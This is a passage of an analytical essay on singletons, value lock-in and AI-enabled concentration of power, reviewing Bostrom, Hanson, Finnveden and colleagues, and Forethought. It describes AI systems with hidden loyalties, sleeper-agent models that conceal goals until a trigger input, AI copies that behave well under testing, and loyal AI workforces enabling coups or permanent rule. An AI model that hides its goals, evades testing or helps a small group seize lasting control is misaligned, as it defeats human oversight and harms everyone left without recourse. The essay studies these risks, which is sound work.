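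The objection is right about the wording, but the definition is easy to repair. Heat death would end a singleton without putting anyone else in charge. The definition need only require that the agency can prevent any threat from a rival or a rebel, and that natural disasters don't bring it down in the period under discussion. Heat death rules out eternal rule but not rule for millions of years. Vacuum decay has no known timetable. Dangers that a singleton could have prevented but failed to foresee, including its own mistakes, would be a greater threat to it.

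### Whether a singleton is likely

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question, but thought it more likely true than not. His reasons were a historical trend, new technologies of control, the possibility that one party makes a breakthrough, and demand for coordination. Any one of these might be enough on its own.

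Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continued to its end, there would be one unit. But the number of independent groups, which has fallen from many thousands to about two hundred, could also stop falling at three or four blocs. The trend has also reversed at times, as when the end of the European colonial empires and of the Soviet Union left the world with more states. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the scale of government has grown over the centuries, and adds that experts and officials in many countries now converge on similar policies in medicine, finance and aviation. Yet he also cites research on how consistently empires rise and fall. A reader of another post on the blog,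 *Beware Competent World Govt*, thought that the trend had already reversed, and that the United Nations, NATO and the European Union were all weakening. The last step may also differ from the earlier ones, because fear of a neighbour has often persuaded people to unite and a world state would have no neighbours.

Some theories of international relations try to explain the trend, which is better than just extrapolating it. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, review several that predict global institutions able to settle disputes and reduce the risk of war. Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, and guesses that it will take about 200 years. In his account, people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and sometimes risk their security to get that recognition. He argues that unequal recognition doesn't last, because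 those denied it keep struggling and those at the top get little satisfaction from being respected by people they look down on. He concludes that only a world state that can stop its members from opting out can guarantee equal recognition to all.

Liberal theorists rely instead on trade, democracy and international institutions. Trade rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022, and these theorists expect the process to end in a close union of states, something like the European Union. Daniel Deudney wants several separate authorities to have to agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons, so that no single centre controls them. Jebari and Adler reasonably treat these outcomes as similar when estimating the risk of extinction, but the differences matter for Bostrom's singleton hypothesis. Wendt's world state is a singleton, a union that members can leave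 is not, and Deudney's system is one only if its authorities can jointly defeat any challenge. The theories therefore support the hypothesis less than one might expect from how many there are.

John Mearsheimer, who belongs to the "realist" school that sees states as driven by the search for security, denies that one power could rule the world. He argues that states won't submit peacefully to institutions that serve as tools of stronger states, and that oceans make distant regions too hard to conquer. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare could overcome the barrier of oceans. Their answer is convincing for Earth, but distance becomes an obstacle again in space, where an order would take more than four years to reach the nearest star and the reply would take as long.

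Bostrom thought that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all help establish a singleton by making opponents easier to find and stop. He also thought that wider use of cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, since it keeps messages hidden from rulers. This protection is probably limited. It might help dissenters much more than a rival power, because encryption hides what conspirators write to one another but not a data centre's demand for electricity or an army's movements. Encryption also doesn't help someone whose own device is compromised.

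For superintelligence, the most important route to a single world authority is a breakthrough. Forethought describes how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody must decide what goals and rules the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have final authority over how every later system behaves. If AGI soon gave the project a decisive advantage, the board could stop anyone else from building a comparable system and claim the resources of space. Outsiders might still prevent this. A government could seize a company that was becoming too strong. Other countries could threaten a government with war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless it shared its models. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

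Yudkowsky distinguished three situations in which a breakthrough might occur. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if developers share nothing. If it is steeper, a leader who shares nothing pulls ahead, but sharing keeps the leader in check. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one discovery can enable its maker to take over even if everyone tries to share. He placed AI in the third situation. Hanson asked for better evidence that AI was so unlike every earlier technology, and observed that people can make any contest winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. This part of the case for a singleton is no stronger than the case for a decisive advantage.

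Catastrophes might also create demand for a singleton. Bostrom observed that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But neither became a world government, even after tens of millions of deaths. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Almost eighty years later, neither has happened. A disaster can also leave states less willing to trust one another, even when they clearly need to coordinate. During the Covid pandemic, as Jebari and Adler recall, governments hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines.

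Much of the hypothesis's remaining plausibility comes from the word "eventually". Suppose that each year brings a 0.1 percent chance that a singleton forms, and that no singleton ever dissolves. The chance that one has formed is then about 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. If singletons can collapse, this reasoning shows only that one will exist at some time. There is also a competing outcome that may be just as hard to reverse, the spread of independent settlements too distant for anyone to control. If p is the yearly chance of a singleton and r the yearly chance of such a dispersal, and whichever comes first rules out the other, the chance that a singleton ever forms is roughly

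p / (p + r)

With p at 0.1 percent and r at 0.3 percent, this comes to 25 percent, however long we wait. Nobody knows the true value of p or r. Bostrom's "more likely than not" is best read as a judgement that unification will probably come before dispersal or extinction.

### The case for a good singleton

In Bostrom's view, a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and a good one could solve problems that a divided world may be unable to. Arms races are the clearest example. They are expensive even without a war, and Jebari and Adler put world military spending in 2023 at 2.4 trillion dollars. They also make states careless. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. A world authority that ended competition between great powers would remove much of the reason for such programmes.

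Researchers disagree about how much a world state would reduce the risk of extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a world state would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the American government has now. The world state would have reason to protect everyone, but the American government already has reason to protect the 4 percent of humanity it governs. The added incentive might not be enough if the danger is as great as some people think. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry that produces the danger, whatever the rulers care about. Their reply is more convincing for wars and arms races than for accidents that could happen under any government.

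Bostrom also considers a state or group that gains a decisive advantage in technology, which it may use to take enormous resources for itself or harm everyone else. A singleton could distribute the gains more fairly if it already existed, but otherwise the privileged group might itself become the singleton. A singleton could also counteract harmful evolutionary pressures by changing which traits help their bearers to multiply, and could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky added that any future in which slavery or child abuse never happens must have some way to stop people from doing certain things anywhere. He found a future without such a safeguard abhorrent. He suggested that the safeguard could be a constitution built into the computers on which minds run, with final control by majority vote, rather than a superintelligent ruler.

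A singleton might emerge before anyone has agreed on its constitution, so Forethought tentatively favours a coalition of democratic governments for the first AGI project. The coalition would work under a temporary agreement with a date for renegotiation, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a state that could create digital citizens could outvote the rest. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from there to all eight billion people, because the first step multiplies the number by a hundred million and the second by only eighty. Stopping at a hundred million would still leave out most of humanity, and those people would probably not be reassured by this argument.

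### The case for keeping rivals

The main argument against a singleton is that everyone's future would depend on one authority. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people can emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and more successful societies serve as an example to reformers. Bostrom noted that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton. The legal scholar Ilya Somin cites historical cases of two of them: foreign armies overthrew the Nazi regime, and the example of freer societies helped bring down the Soviet bloc. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), therefore considered any movement towards world government the great political danger.

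Democracy would not remove the problem. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that voters already know too little about national politics and would know less about a world government's, and that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. A good singleton might preserve different societies, as Bostrom suggested, and let people move between them. People would then have somewhere to go and other societies to learn from, but only as long as the singleton allowed it.

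Hanson's objections would apply even to a world government with good intentions. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that any power strong enough to destroy itself will eventually do so because of a mood or a run of bad judgement. In a decentralised world, others would take over its place and resources, but a single world government would leave nobody to do so. He therefore regards competition and selection as a more reliable long-term remedy than central control. His tentative best guess is that self-destruction under a world government is the largest danger still ahead of humanity.

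The argument depends on how far the damage reaches. If a power has a yearly chance p of destroying everyone, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If any given power has a 0.01 percent chance of destroying itself each year, a single world government has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Ten rival powers that can each destroy only themselves do far better, because the survivors can replace any that fail. But if each of the ten can destroy everyone, the chance that anyone survives that long falls to about 1 in 22,000. One reader of Overcoming Bias therefore saw disarmament under a world government as a way to prevent collective suicide. Another pointed out that governments are designed to stop a passing mood from becoming policy, so their risk may be much lower than Hanson's comparison with a suicidal person suggests.

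Hanson also worries about slow decline, which he calls rot. Large software systems become so entangled that their owners replace them, legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, and industries with very few firms innovate less. But whole biospheres keep accumulating innovations even as individual organisms age and die. Hanson doesn't say which of these a world government would resemble, and he asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. A central authority that dealt only with planet-wide threats and basic rights would leave most competition in place, much like Bostrom's unobtrusive machine.

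Hanson once took some reassurance from government incompetence, because he doubted that existing forms of government could manage a whole world for long. He later saw a worse possibility in futarchy, his proposal for a government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world government that became highly competent through futarchy might suppress every rival and please its residents while civilisation slowly shrank towards extinction. The same worry applies to a government aided by a superintelligence, since the government's competence would make its errors about goals harder to correct.

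Even people who want a singleton have to consider how it would come about. Hanson conceded to Yudkowsky that a singleton might be desirable if we could choose what sort we got, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Bostrom also recognised that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous, but added that trying to prevent one could be too in some situations. A takeover plan can do harm even if it would have failed. Hanson argued that if an AI project announces that its system will take over the world, others may respond with force long before they find out whether it could.

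## How control could last for millions of years

The argument's fourth premise is that a single world authority with advanced AI could last for millions of years if it chose to. No government so far has lasted more than a few thousand years, even on a generous count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for the premise in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument could hold even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

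### What lock-in means

By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a feature of the long-run future locks in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. They judge uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as chance, rather than by what people at the time believe. A dictator who feels sure that his system will last forever hasn't locked it in if this observer would expect a coup.

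The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had used the term for a point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The two definitions often agree. Human extinction counts as lock-in under both, since it leaves humanity with one possible future and nobody to alter it. But Ord's definition leaves unclear who must be unable to make the change.

Suppose citizens could amend their constitution by a simple vote but almost certainly never will. The constitution is locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition but not by Ord's, because the citizens could change it next year. The case is harder if the constitution is enforced by AI guards who have the power to change it, but whose makers gave them a strong dislike of amendments. It is then hard to say whether change is "almost impossible", and Finnveden and colleagues chose a different definition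 because of difficulties like this.

They acknowledge that their own definition has the drawback of treating two different cases alike. In one, a society has thought about its values for thousands of years and is now very unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen to a good argument. In the other, a ruler made a rash decision and had robots enforce it. Ord's definition separates the two cases, because the reflective society can still change course. Their definition is better for predicting the future, and Ord's is better for describing what people would have lost.

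Neither definition requires a tyrant. The spread of independent space settlements beyond anyone's control would also be lock-in. According to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, Ord's list of permanent dystopias includes one that a small group enforces, one that people mistakenly want, and one that people don't want but can't coordinate to change.

### Why rulers have lost control so far

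Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. In passages from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that he posted at Econlib, he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China instead changed after their leaders died. Soviet rulers killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan concludes that a regime must control the succession to last. But it must also keep up with richer rivals, which means exposing its future leaders to foreign societies where life is visibly better, and they may then lose faith in the system.

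This dilemma would disappear if there were no freer societies left to compare with. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the absence of such societies among the changes that Caplan thought could make totalitarian rule far more stable, along with better surveillance and longer-lived leaders. A reader of Caplan's post at Econlib gave ancient Egypt as an example of a state that survived for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egyptian dynasties did fall, however, so the form of government lasted much longer than any one family's rule.

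It isn't clear how much the deaths of rulers matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. This is compatible with Caplan's view, since he was explaining why regimes soften, not why individual dictators fall. Over a million years, even a small risk at each succession would be serious. If every ruler governed for twenty years, there would be 50,000 successions, and the risk at each would have to be about 1 in 72,000 to give an even chance that none went wrong.

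Finnveden and colleagues group the past causes of collapse under four headings and argue that AGI could remove each of them:

| Cause of collapse | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world with no independent powers |
| Ageing and succession | Communist rule softened after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems that don't age or die |
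| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A lead too large for an invention to overturn, or an end to invention |
| Rebellion | Armies and security forces have carried out coups or allowed them | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials |

The rest of their argument is about whether these remedies would work.

### Storing values without errors

An authority that wants its successors to follow its values must first record them. Writing preserves too little for this. For example, nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues expect much fuller records. An institution could store a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human mind that runs on a computer, and ask for its opinion. If nobody can build one, the institution could store an AI system that had spent a long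 time questioning the founders about difficult cases. The values might be as simple as a ban on certain weapons or as complicated as whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

The record must then survive the failures of the hardware that holds it. The basic method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose that each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. A majority of five fails only if at least three are wrong, and the chance of that is

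10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about once in 100,000 cases. (The 10 is the number of ways to pick the three wrong copies.) A majority of three fails about once in 3,400 cases and a majority of seven about once in 2.9 million. Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times less likely, so reliability rises much faster than cost.

If a computer also repairs the copies regularly, it can correct errors before they accumulate. For example, if each bit in a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has a 15 in a trillion chance of flipping on any given day, more than 99 percent of the bits in a single copy would flip at least once in a billion years. If the computer instead kept five copies of each bit and reset them every day to the majority value, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving that long without an error. Somebody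 would have to supply electricity and replace old hardware throughout, so this method could preserve a civilisation's values only while that civilisation still functioned.

The institution must also run its stored minds, and a long computation gives errors many chances to occur. Engineers can divide the computation into steps, perform each step several times on separate hardware, and pass on the most common answer. A computation with w steps needs an error chance per step well below 1/w. Because extra copies reduce the error chance exponentially, the number of copies has to grow only in proportion to log w. The total number of operations is then proportional to

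w log w

instead of w. Going from a trillion steps to a million trillion therefore multiplies the work by 1.5 million instead of by a million. Finnveden and colleagues trace this result to the mathematician John von Neumann, and add that later methods are even more efficient.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. That is reasonable for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, and no way of arranging the data inside that machine could preserve it. An institution could guard against local accidents by keeping copies in many places, but this gives less protection against a design flaw or computer virus that affects every site. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one fault corrupts all five copies, the majority fails about eleven times as often as in the first calculation, and adding more copies barely helps.

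Formation Research accepts that institutions could preserve values this way, and proposes ways to prevent it. For example, designers might make a ruling AI restart at fixed intervals, or might add random errors to it while it runs. The group acknowledges that restarts would not work on a system sophisticated enough to modify its own architecture.

### AI staff in place of human supporters

Stored values have an effect only if somebody acts on them. Rulers now depend on people who also want other things, such as status or survival, and who can desert. North Korea's leaders tried to keep their regime unchanged, but according to Formation Research, each new leader still differed from the last in personality, health and competence. With AGI, machines could do all the work that a regime needs to survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could take a snapshot of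 a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The regime would then have no human officers or guards who could organise a coup or allow one to happen.

This assumes that these systems are loyal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is an unsolved problem, but argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of it. The AI needs to be only about as capable as a human. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster systems that it didn't trust. And its values need not match its founders' exactly. A founder might prefer handing power once to an AI that mostly shared his values over passing it down an endless line of human heirs. If people built AGI without solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would more likely end up ruling the world than leave human politics as it was. They don't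 discuss whether that kind of rule would last.

### Keeping goals from drifting

Perfect copying can't prevent value drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that learns may change its goals even without errors. An AI that helps to govern the world has to learn about new places, inventions and threats. This learning might not change its goals if its designers could store them separately from its other knowledge, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's could be too. The meaning of a goal can also change. An institution founded to protect democracy would have to decide who counts as a voter once minds can copy themselves.

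Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could limit drift by resetting its AI systems. In a hard case, the institution would start up the original mind, give it the relevant facts, and ask for a ruling. To check the ruling, it would give the evidence to several copies in different orders and let them discuss it. If their answers depended on the order, something irrelevant had influenced them. AI systems with routine jobs would return frequently to a tested state. Those that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to drift. A supervisor wouldn't have to understand every decision, as long as it could stop a catastrophic one. Where drift is random, a majority vote among many systems would overrule the few that had changed.

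A majority vote among copies of one mind protects much less against drift that isn't random, because the copies share the same weaknesses. If an argument persuades one copy, it will probably persuade most of the others. Less-informed supervisors might notice the change, but they might also block a change of mind that the founders would have welcomed, because learning something important can look very much like being corrupted from the outside.

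Testing might also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it received an input its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The institution could supervise a system closely whenever such an input appeared, and could inspect the system's internal computations if someone had learned to interpret them. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote resources to this could eventually develop highly transparent AI.

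An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AI systems away from troubling arguments, halt philosophy, or halt technological and social change altogether so that no unfamiliar situation arose. Even a value system that would not survive reflection could last if the institution allowed nobody to reflect on it. Given all these options, Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate almost any internal source of drift it wanted to. But an institution that halted technology too early would be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

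### Rivals and natural disasters

A loyal institution could still lose to an enemy, so Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times what the world produces. The plan therefore depends on much cheaper computing. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, and AGI might speed up the fall and make the world much richer.

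Such complete surveillance may also be unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it or escaping to parts of space it didn't control. It might not have to censor ideas, because it could tolerate disagreement from people who couldn't threaten it. New inventions would still favour some groups over others, but a faction that started with almost nothing would need an enormous advantage to win. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about cyber attacks, because a hack might do worldwide damage under a centralised government, which it couldn't do in a divided world. They also point out that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let its citizens change it by voting.

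Natural disasters are a smaller danger, but they matter over such a long time. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, an authority needs a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Ord estimated the risk that natural disasters will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or roughly 1 in a million per year. That risk alone would reduce the chance of lasting a million years to about 37 percent, so the authority would have to be hardier than humanity is now to have an even chance. Finnveden and colleagues give good reasons to think it would be. Diseases don't infect computers. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption does most of its worldwide harm by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

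The authority would not have to be this safe from the start. Finnveden and colleagues expect that it could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. If the yearly risk of collapse began at 0.1 percent, more than a thousand times too high, but halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18 percent. Such gradual lock-in might have no clear start, which would make it harder for opponents to know when to resist.

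### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain that AI systems could be aligned and would stay aligned, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate completely. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and leave more time for unforeseen physical events. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for that long. They think their arguments give fairly robust support to a weaker claim, that there is at least a 20 percent chance that such stability is feasible.

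These judgements are about what is feasible, not what people will do. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they couldn't later change. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, treats the danger as somewhat less urgent than the most pressing problems because several unlikely things would have to happen first. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why people might want stability, including some that have little to do with tyranny. For instance, if AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, human leaders might have to stabilise the world just to survive and stay in office for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had done that, keeping it stable for a few thousand more years might take little extra effort.

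### Objections to lasting control

The philosopher William MacAskill brought lock-in to a wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares society to molten glass that is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively easy to change now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows societies starting out malleable and then becoming rigid. Doubts about the historical pattern do little to weaken the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, which predicts that a new technology will make the future different from the past.

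Robin Hanson's criticisms of MacAskill bear more directly on their argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is not enough to produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers keep altering it and it "consistently rots". He also finds it easy to imagine a world in which immortals compete and none takes over.

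Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it alone. Their institution could also restart its founders to judge a dispute, or replace its whole staff with copies of its most loyal employee, which no firm or nation has been able to do. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer. Old programs often fail because the systems around them have changed, and resetting a program to its original state doesn't fix that. An institution would have to either keep adapting its software, and in doing so could drift, or prevent its surroundings from changing. Stagnation would probably solve the problem on Earth, but an institution that grew and explored would have to keep adapting.

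Hanson also says that MacAskill confuses two ways in which values could stop changing. One power might take over and impose its own values, or competition might continue until the values best suited to winning became the most common, without anyone choosing that outcome. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies with the power to regulate competition. He therefore thinks that MacAskill underestimates the danger of his proposed "long reflection", in which humanity would avoid irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while it worked out what a good future would be. Any body strong enough to protect such a period might also be strong enough to end it on its own terms. This criticism is about how people might cause lock-in by accident, and it depends on lasting central control being feasible.

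Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he conceded that his treatment of it had been "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that most of his case would survive without it. He still found lock-in plausible, because he thought technology could greatly reduce many of the things that have kept societies changing, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural events and governments' inability to see everything that happens. A government could even run digital people in a virtual environment that reset itself whenever anything important changed.

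The exception in Karnofsky's account is competition between societies, because better technology doesn't stop governments from attacking one another. He says this competition might still end if the first developer of advanced AI consolidated power, the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space proved easy to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could make such a treaty binding. Each side could build its automated forces to be verifiably unable to break the agreement, which might then last even if both sides came to regret it.

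If competition continued, the future might still be predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and fight for resources, because they have outcompeted any others. This would be lock-in on Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but it would give nobody control. Karnofsky also thinks people might deliberately preserve a third kind of future that stays free and unpredictable. One of his arguments for expecting lock-in is that a society that rejects it must keep rejecting it, while a society that wants it may need only a few years to make it permanent. This asymmetry exists only if permanent control is feasible, so it can't support the claim that such control is feasible.

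Moral reflection might also undermine the idea that an early ruler's values decide everything. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, institutions with very different founders could end up acting similarly. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then be false of institutions that took philosophy seriously, though it would still hold for those that refused to investigate. A ruler could therefore still lock in a moral error by preventing anyone from looking for these truths.

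### Control across interstellar distances

Settling space protects against a disaster on any single planet, but it also weakens central control. Earth could supervise colonies around a few nearby stars with a delay of some years. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a colony on its far side that asked for advice might wait more than 100,000 years for a reply. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the colony wouldn't need advice if it carried a perfect copy of the founding values and the minds that interpret them. Two colonies that met after a long separation could settle their differences using a procedure that both had carried from the start.

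Expansion therefore makes it more likely that some part of the regime survives, but less likely that the whole of it stays united. Suppose that a regime founds 1,000 colonies and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of drifting away from the founders' values. The chance that all 1,000 drift is practically zero, but the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 percent. On average, ten would drift, and any of them might grow into a rival. To have even a 50 percent chance of staying united, the regime would have to keep the risk per colony below about 0.07 percent, and lower still if it founded more colonies.

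The outcome would then depend on whether attack or defence is easier in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that defence probably has the advantage. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and a defender could surround its star system with dust, which would destroy a spacecraft arriving at close to the speed of light. These advantages would help a loyal colony resist invaders, but they would be just as useful to a disloyal colony resisting forces sent to retake it. If defence is easier, local control is therefore more likely to last than central control.

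The same physics gives a large advantage to whoever expands first. Self-reproducing probes could be very light, since they would not have to carry people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. Pursuers could hardly overtake probes moving that fast. A regime that had already claimed every star within reach would have less to fear from people who left without permission, since they would have nowhere unclaimed to settle. Until it had claimed those stars, one unauthorised launch could found a civilisation that the regime might never be able to suppress.

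A regime could do less in advance about alien civilisations than about any other rival, because they might already be stronger than it was when the two first met. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes that nobody can rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable regime, but cite models in which first contact is probably billions of years away, which would leave rule for millions of years unaffected. If defence is easy, a regime might keep the territory it already held even after contact. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should make all but the nearest few dozen galaxies unreachable, and an institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never face outside interference again.

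## Companies, governments and small groups as the holders of the strongest systems

An authority that lasted for millions of years could begin with humans. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because an obedient AI system serves whoever gives it orders, and the people with the newest version may have far more capable help than anyone else. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, as saying that whoever controls an "army of superintelligences" could control the country "one way or another". He was talking about a single country, but a group that took over the country with the best AI might then use its lead against everyone else.

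### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed a great many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers and police enforce a government's decisions, officials carry them out, and taxes on what people earn and produce pay for all of it. Dean Ball (2026) starts from this dependence in the opening post of *AI Futures*, a blog by the OpenAI team he leads, though he writes that the views are his own. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Hume meant this to apply to despots as well as to free governments, since even a tyrant who can force his subjects to obey has to persuade his guards.

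Automation could free rulers from each of these needs. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, AI could do the work of officials, and a government could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxes on wages. Ball concludes that power may no longer depend on a bargain with the rest of society. People might still vote and have formal rights, but they would have little ability to make a government respect their votes or rights.

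Oil states are a partial precedent for a fully automated state. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post by a researcher with the group EuroSafeAI, points out that oil states don't depend on taxing their people's incomes and usually have poor political records. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil revenue alone doesn't determine how a country is governed. But unlike even the richest oil state, a fully automated state would not need human police.

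The post also describes how AI could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. Workers now receive about 55 percent of national income as pay, and that share would fall if AI did more of the work. Competition might move the profits from AI laboratories to chip makers or to businesses that use AI, but they would still go to the owners of capital. Workers would also lose the ability to pressure a government by striking.

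The need for cooperation makes coups difficult for a further reason. Each soldier or official has to guess what the others will do, and a plot can fail because too many people expect it to fail. It can also leak. Suppose that a plot needs n people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does so is

0.95ⁿ

If each person in a plot independently has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, the plot has about a 60 percent chance of surviving with 10 people, 8 percent with 50 and 0.6 percent with 100. If loyal machines did most of the work and the plot needed only three people, its chance would be 86 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and real plotters choose their associates carefully, but the calculation shows how much protection comes from a plot needing many people. According to the EuroSafeAI post, democracies prevent coups mainly through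 a shared sense of who the legitimate government is, several institutions that can each block a decision, and professional norms. All of these work because a plotter needs many people to go along.

### Three ways to stage an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI in place of the human supporters a coup used to need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of the danger. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Some of these abilities have begun to appear, but nobody has robots that could replace an army.

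Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of such a system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 billion to 50 billion workers. That range depends entirely on the assumption about efficiency, but even a workforce a thousand times smaller would be larger than most armies.

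Such a workforce could be made loyal to a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law and ethical norms. But even leaders with no plans to seize power have ordinary reasons to want obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry because of tension with a rival. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Years later, if a head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

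AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law or the public while secretly working for a particular person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of this danger, particularly if they have already replaced their engineers with obedient AI. No human employee could then notice the loyalty, and each generation of systems could pass it on to the next, and eventually to systems used by an army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them, but these experiments don't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of redesign or the testing that an army would do first.

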